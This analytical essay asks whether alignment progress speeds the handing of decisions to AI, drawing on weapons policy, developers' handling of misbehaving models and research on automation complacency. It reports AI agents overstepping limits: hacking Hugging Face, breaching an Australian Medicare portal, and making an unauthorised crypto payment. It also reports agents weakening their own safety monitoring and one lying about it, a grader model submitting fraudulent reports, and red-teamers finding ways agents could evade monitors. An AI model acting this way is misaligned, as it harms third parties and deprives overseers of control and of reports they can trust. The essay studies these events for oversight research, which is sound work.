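Amodei's first objection fits the argument that alignment progress speeds delegation. A developer withheld its system because it was unreliable, said that it might supply one that worked, and offered to help with the research. If the research had succeeded, the objection would no longer have applied, and the case for keeping soldiers in charge would have had to rest on other reasons. One such reason is that soldiers can refuse an order, which perfectly obedient weapons would not do. Amodei came close to this when he praised the critical judgement of professional troops, but his point was that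 autonomous weapons could not yet be relied on to match it.

In surveillance, unreliability protects people directly. A government might search the records of 100 million adults for 1,000 people who organise protests. If its AI wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would produce about a million false leads, far more than the police could follow up. If better AI cut that rate to 0.001%, it would produce about 1,000 false leads, and the police could investigate everyone on the list. The improvement would spare nearly a million people from false suspicion, but it would also make the search worth doing.

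Anthropic's refusal had limited effect because Hegseth had other suppliers, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would predict. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Even a developer that behaves as the halt assumption predicts can't keep an unreliable system out of an army that can buy one elsewhere. Amodei seems to accept this. He told CBS that private companies could not keep deciding such questions in the long run and that Congress should set the limits.

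### Commitments to human control

Some governments have begun to promise that people will keep making certain decisions however good AI becomes. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two years later, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this promise.

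The same month, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower route to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

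On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed using Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which is still only a proposal. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Such incidents would presumably include an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal in June.

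None of these commitments is legally binding, but domestic and European law do contain binding rules of this kind. The European Union's data-protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, however accurate the processing is. It allows exceptions, including where national law authorises such decisions. It might not have protected the Dutch families, because officials had looked at the claims that the risk model selected. A government can satisfy a requirement for human involvement by having someone approve whatever the machine recommends.

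A promise of human control also becomes harder to keep as AI improves. While AI is unreliable, a commander who insists on approving each target both keeps the promise and prevents mistakes. Once the system chooses targets more accurately than the commander's staff, the same approval takes time and may add errors, and an enemy that doesn't wait for it gains an advantage. Leaders would then keep the promise only if they valued human control for its own sake or could check that their rivals were keeping it too.

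Military planning is moving faster than the talks in Geneva, where experts have until late 2028 to finish their text. The Pentagon aims to have an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will unite its drone programmes, in operation about a year earlier. The target date is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026).

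## What AI developers did when their own models misbehaved

AI developers are better placed than an army or a tax office to notice when a model disobeys its instructions, because they train it, test it before anyone else uses it and keep records of what it does. They also employ many of the people who worry most about AI. Dai's argument depends on the halt assumption, which should hold for AI developers if it holds for anyone. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found serious misbehaviour in their own models and had to decide whether to keep building, using and selling them.

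### OpenAI's published incidents

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, though they hurt nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI then set up a web page to disclose such cases. By 16 October the page listed 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

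One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted, so these look more like failures of alignment than of skill. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

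OpenAI often learned of the misbehaviour months late. For example, it discovered the 26 June wallet payment in September. It could not have held a model back in July because of that payment, so the delay is not evidence against the halt assumption. The relevant evidence is what OpenAI did once it knew.

OpenAI tightened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. Forlini mentions no product that OpenAI withdrew or restricted because of the incidents. GPT-6 Astra was its flagship model by mid-October, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by November. In many cases there was nothing to withdraw. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six incidents disclosed in September all involved unreleased models. OpenAI could still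 have postponed its next release until it understood the behaviour, but it evidently did not wait long.

Outsiders had even less chance to react. In May, OpenAI's agents began taking over a German-language wiki about coding, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident because it resembled cases the company had already shared. Dai's first premise covers policymakers as well as company leaders, and policymakers can't act on a problem that a company doesn't disclose.

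In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter control of AI. The breach supports Christiano's claim about harm, since Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained or supervised the agent, and a better-aligned agent would not have breached the portal.

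### Monitoring in place of a solution

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

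Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test of that monitoring, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several ways an agent could escape notice. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

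OpenAI has also paused an internal deployment after a model misbehaved, and used the time to build safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised the pause but complained that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment gets in the way of a planned deployment. Dai made a similar concession when he narrowed his argument to safety problems likely to block deployment.

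The safeguards are an example of AI control, which tries to limit the damage a misaligned model can do instead of changing what the model tries to do. A finance director does much the same by capping the payments an agent can make. Control weakens the argument that solving an alignment problem removes a reason to wait, because a company that thinks it can catch the bad behaviour may stop waiting long before anyone solves the problem. In that case, the argument applies better to research on monitoring, because monitoring lets the company go ahead.

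### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic has also disclosed misbehaviour by models that it went on to sell. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and faults. Thirteen involved Claude Mythos Preview, seven involved Opus 4.7 and one involved Opus 4.6. Anthropic sold both Opus models. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, but it did so because the model was too good at finding security weaknesses that attackers could use.

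On 30 November Amodei announced a broader set of delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that companies needed to slow down. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

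Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. Amodei explained that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

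Anthropic made sacrifices to take these steps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Investors didn't seem to mind. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. One reader of Amodei's essay wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, though Anthropic has given METR and other evaluators access similar to an employee's.

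In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It estimates that the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research. The wait would then postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, probably because each new model would start helping to build the next one later.

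Competition helps explain why the delays are short. Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A commenter defending Amodei illustrated this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

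The calculation changes if rivals might follow. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, Anthropic should stop whenever it thinks the others are more than about 57% likely to stop too. Amodei says the company wants to set an example for other developers, but it could test their reaction with a six-week delay, which would set it back much less than stopping completely.

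### Misuse and misalignment as reasons to wait

The companies held back different things for different reasons.

| Decision | What it held back | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview | General release | Misuse for cyberattacks |
| Anthropic paused releases of new frontier models | General release | Inadequate misuse filters |
| Anthropic limited its staff's use of a model | Internal use | Need for more testing, monitoring and controls |
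| OpenAI paused an internal deployment | Internal use | Misaligned behaviour |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | Training | Alignment, and protecting the model from theft |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait | Use in capabilities research | Speed at which AI improves AI |

In both decisions about general release, the main worry was what customers might do with the model. Misaligned behaviour mattered more in decisions about training and internal use. This makes sense because a company can choose and supervise its own staff but knows little about most of its customers.

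A misuse filter makes a model refuse some of its user's requests. Research that aligned the model more closely with its user's intentions would not have satisfied Anthropic's standard for release, and might have made misuse easier. Progress on intent alignment with users would therefore do little to remove the clearest restraint so far on selling new models. Misuse and misbehaviour by the model can overlap, though. Johnson includes unauthorised actions by the model among the dangers that Anthropic hopes to reduce with its new safeguards.

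Progress against misuse does seem to have sped up a release. On 9 June, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and described its abilities as similar. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes another model, Mythos 5, as a version of Fable without its strict safeguards, so the safeguards probably made the release possible. This is what Dai's argument predicts for a visible problem, since developers found a good enough solution and released a capable model sooner than they otherwise would have.

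On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Meeting a developer's own standard is therefore only one condition for release, and officials may not accept research that satisfies the developer.

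### Models that stay inside the company

Misalignment may become a bigger obstacle to release as models improve. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some also fear that executives will choose profit over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

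One option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to write code and run experiments. The public would be safer from some kinds of misuse, but the company would have a powerful system that its rivals, customers and most legislators lacked. People who worry about concentrated power could find that worse than a general release.

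Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) gives the best available estimate of what such delegation has achieved. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

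At double speed, a company makes a year's progress in six months, so a delay of 2–3 days is tiny by comparison. The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much work AI has taken over. If AI research were a fixed list of tasks done one after another, and AI accounted for the whole speed-up, it would have to take over at least half of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it. This is only a guide, because real research also depends on computing power and on what people choose to study.

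METR measured the pace of progress, not how much authority Anthropic gives its models. A researcher may let Claude write and run every experiment and still decide which results matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. In a review published the same day, METR said Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its amended securities filing (November 2026), it said it had based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

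When their own models misbehaved, AI developers seem to have added supervision more often than they reduced delegation. OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring while following ordinary instructions, and OpenAI responded by monitoring more. Developers may tolerate faults in their own agents that would worry a hospital or a bank because they gain a lot from systems that speed up their research, and because their engineers can often check code by running it.

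### How much restraint alignment progress could remove

Solving a problem can speed up deployment by at most the delay the problem would have caused. If Anthropic had met its new standard for alignment and security in November, it could have started pretraining six weeks earlier. The AI Futures Project estimates that dangerous capabilities would then have arrived only 2–3 days sooner. A better-aligned model is worth a few days' acceleration, even to someone who worries about delegation.

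This reasoning applies to one delay, and the next could be much longer. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right about the strongest models, a breakthrough in alignment might lead companies to release systems they would otherwise have kept internal for years. So the claim that alignment progress speeds up delegation fits the record of 2026 poorly but may fit the next few years better. It would become more accurate if developers became more cautious.

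Government rules could have the same effect. Johnson reports that Amodei discusses two ways governments could slow AI down. They could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block new models until safety measures catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. This approach would also write the halt assumption into law, since a company could proceed immediately once it solved the safety problems. That is sensible if the danger is an accident or misuse, but it gives society no extra time to prepare for models that work as intended.

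Limits on computing would apply however well aligned the models became. The AI Futures Project considers them more promising than Amodei does, and argues that, for now, the pace of development shouldn't depend on companies' evidence of safety. Amodei proposes that a company wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. This wait wouldn't depend on alignment either. Lifland reports that applying it to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

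## Whether people check AI less as it becomes more reliable

Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply when a company formally deploys a new model. Delegation can also grow without a formal decision, because people stop checking a system that is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency. For example, a finance director may still require a clerk to approve every payment after the clerk has started approving them all without reading them.

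### Attention and skill

The problem predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can enlarge its human operator's problems instead of removing them. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the process and take over when something abnormal happens. The operator gets little practice at running the process but has to run it when that is hardest. Bainbridge thought the operator's contribution may become more crucial as control systems become more advanced.

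The operator can lose attention, skill or both. A clerk who has approved a thousand correct payments may not check the next one closely, or may do so but no longer be able to recognise a forged invoice. A bonus for catching errors might restore the clerk's attention, but the clerk would need practice to regain the skill.

Suppose a firm replaces its payment agent with a better one, and the clerk relaxes.

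| Per 1,000 payments | Old agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share the clerk catches | 80% | 10% |
| Errors the clerk catches | 80 | 1 |
| Errors that get through | 20 (2%) | 9 (0.9%) |

The agent now makes 10 errors instead of 100, but the number that get through falls only from 20 to nine, because the clerk corrects one payment where they used to correct 80. If the clerk had kept catching 80% of the errors, only two would have got through. Human judgement now has almost no effect on the payments, even though the firm's rules are the same.

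The firm is still better off in this example, and would be even if the clerk caught nothing. But a smaller improvement could leave it worse off. If the agent's error rate fell only to 5% and the clerk relaxed just as much, 45 errors would get through, more than twice as many as before. Complacency is therefore most harmful when a system is good enough to be trusted but not to work unchecked, which resembles Krueger's "ditch of danger".

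Complacency also makes the agent look more reliable than it is. The number of errors the clerk catches falls from 80 to 1. If those are mostly the errors the director hears about, the agent seems 80 times more reliable when it is only ten times more reliable. The director may then move the clerk to other work.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a model in which better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, as Athey, Bryan and Gans had also suggested. A recruiter can either make the effort to investigate a job candidate and get the right answer, or rely on the AI. The recruiter always investigates if the AI is useless and has no need to if it is perfect. Between these extremes, the AI can be convincing enough that the recruiter skips an investigation that would have exposed a mistake. For example, if the effort of investigating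 outweighs a fifth of the value of a right decision, but no more, the recruiter will skip it whenever the AI's advice leaves them more than 80% sure.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone, with the first 12 for practice. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

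Recruiters with the 75% AI followed its advice less often and spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI. Their judgments were also slightly more accurate, though the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that accounted for their confidence. Both groups did better than recruiters with no AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes instead that the recruiters deferred to the AI too little, and that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better AI, so their interventions led to about 11 fewer correct decisions in every 100.

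He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. It only just reached significance, and the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, so the wording may have mattered more than the numbers. He is more confident that the difference in recruiters' time and effort is real. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people try less hard when they hear that an AI is very good, but weak evidence that a firm should buy a worse one.

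### Doctors without their AI

To find out whether people lose skill when they use AI, researchers have to test them without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using records from four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

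The 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months or so afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The data are consistent with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A trial of only the later period would show a gain of about three percentage points from the AI, although the doctors had apparently done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit reported in randomised trials of such AI. If so, the unaided performance of people who have become used to AI is a poor standard for judging it.

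In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The clinics did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the later period because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

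Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, and its doctors' detection rate without AI held steady. The decline in Poland is therefore a warning about what can happen, but finding out how common it is would take the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues call for.

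### Programmers and coding agents

The best evidence on current models comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In early 2026, the agent asked for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

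But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work) compared with 5% for beginners. Most often, they did so to correct it or supply technical details it lacked. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every step, while experienced users watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Lawyers or doctors might supervise an agent differently, because they can't test its work by running it, as programmers can with code.

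These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, not how people treat better and worse models. Anthropic's own staff provide a closer comparison. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. They may have become complacent, or there may have been less to correct. Anthropic later analyzed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations on METR's behalf, choosing a period that spanned a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after the release.

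Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains a more direct test of attention. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. So the company had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Either tiredness or trust could explain that drop, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs.

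People do use their judgement when an agent asks them about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for permission.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, replacing human approval of each action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its account shows how inattention can lead to formal delegation, since people stopped reading the approval requests and this became a reason to stop sending them.

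The change also fits two of the views on alignment progress. Better safety technology led a developer to remove a human check, and the business customers who adopted auto mode now complete about 25% more pieces of code. But a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests. For those users, the automated check adds protection to work they had already delegated, as Christiano would expect.

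### When less checking makes sense

Checking less may be the right response to a more reliable system, since a check is worth making if it prevents more loss than it costs. Assume that each payment is about $8,400, Coupa's average, and that a misdirected payment is lost for good. The clerk in the example above then saved the firm an average of $672 per payment checked with the old agent. With the better agent, the clerk saves $8.40, which might not cover the time the check takes.

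But a clerk who still caught 80% of the better agent's errors would save about $67 per payment. The check seems hardly worth making partly because the clerk has stopped paying attention. Before dropping it, the firm should find out what a careful check would catch, perhaps by thoroughly auditing a small random sample or by planting errors, as Anthropic's vendor did. It should also allow for rare disasters, since an average error rate is a poor guide to the risk of a fraud that could fool the agent on every payment at once.

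The reply is strongest when people have that kind of evidence. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI would be good for people, but also wants strong evidence of alignment first. When the evidence is good, making a person approve every action may only waste their time and teach them to stop reading what they approve. Anthropic argues against laws that would require such approval, and says the important thing is that people can monitor an agent and intervene.

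Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that more capable agents need not be more autonomous, because developers can choose how much autonomy to give them. For instance, a developer could have an agent ask users to approve a few important plans instead of hundreds of small commands. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people would give those requests some thought.

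### Handing over one's own judgement

An audit can establish whether a payment went to the right supplier, but not whether someone should leave their partner, because that depends on what the person values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied reliance on AI for this kind of decision in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI to look for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

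The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed someone's delusion that the government was plotting against them. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1% of conversations about software. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

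Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by their standard, and the same presumably applies to a clerk who relies on a good payment agent. They also accept that deferring to someone else can be reasonable.

Users seem to like some conversations that put their judgement at risk. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of favourable ratings than average. These riskier conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may only reflect a change in who was giving ratings.

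Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions. By agency they mean people's power to control their own future. Someone with a few predictable wishes is easier to satisfy than someone with many changing ones, so a system that is good at satisfying people may narrow what they want, even if it doesn't seek power or deceive anyone.

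Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with simulations in which an AI recommends actions and learns from the results. If one option does well by chance, the AI recommends it more, the simulated person chooses it more, and the AI has fewer chances to learn about the alternatives. When the AI could also affect people's values, it changed them drastically, even though its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want designers to make preserving agency a separate goal and to penalise an AI for reducing it.

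The ratings of Claude's conversations support part of this argument, because they suggest that training a model on what users like may reward some of the behaviour that weakens users' judgement. But a favourable rating doesn't show that Claude changed what anybody wanted, and severe risks were rare. Programmers also interrupt their AI agents more as they gain experience, which doesn't suggest that they are losing their agency. This evidence gives little support to Mitelut and colleagues' claim that intent alignment depletes agency by design, though it doesn't refute the claim, which mainly concerns superhuman AI.

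Mitelut and colleagues' argument also depends on what "intent-aligned" means. An AI that changes its user's wishes to make them easier to satisfy arguably isn't trying to do what the user wants, so it wouldn't be intent-aligned in Christiano's sense. They anticipate this kind of objection and answer that most safety research relies on human judgement to catch problems, and an AI can influence that judgement too.

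Their remedy has a drawback, since they think AI must increasingly judge whether people are losing agency. They even suggest that AI might be safer if it chose people's goals for them. Sharma and colleagues would see a danger in that, because they think an AI that replaces the user's values with its own may disempower the user even if its intentions are good.

### Personal reliance and society's control

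Heavy individual reliance on AI and society's loss of control over important matters can each happen without the other. If one clerk stops reading invoices, the firm can retrain the clerk or hire another. If clerks at every firm stopped for twenty years, there might be nobody left who could train new ones. But even clerks who read every invoice carefully could lose their bargaining power if firms could do without them. Better supervision habits would help preserve clerks' skills but not their bargaining power.

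Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe that scenario as more permanent and more structural than anything they measured, because it removes the actions people could take to influence society. They suggest the two might be connected because people will compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less and less, the economy could drift away from what people want while people still seem to be doing the work.

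Human subordinates are also a check on their superiors, because they sometimes refuse. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to this check when the subordinate is a machine, by having people instruct agents to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that people sought more cheating when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly and could, for example, set the machine a broad goal, whether they had chosen to delegate or had to. A finance director who would never tell a clerk to falsify an invoice might tell an agent to cut costs without asking how it will do so.

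Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine agents that received written instructions. People didn't always request more cheating from machines than from humans, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Rules that forbade cheating on the specific task reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

An AI agent that cheats when asked is doing what its user wants, so aligning it more closely with the user would not make it refuse. A firm or government could require a second person to approve the agent's work, but that person can only block problems they notice. If they respond like Anthropic's testers, they will approve most of the dangerous requests.
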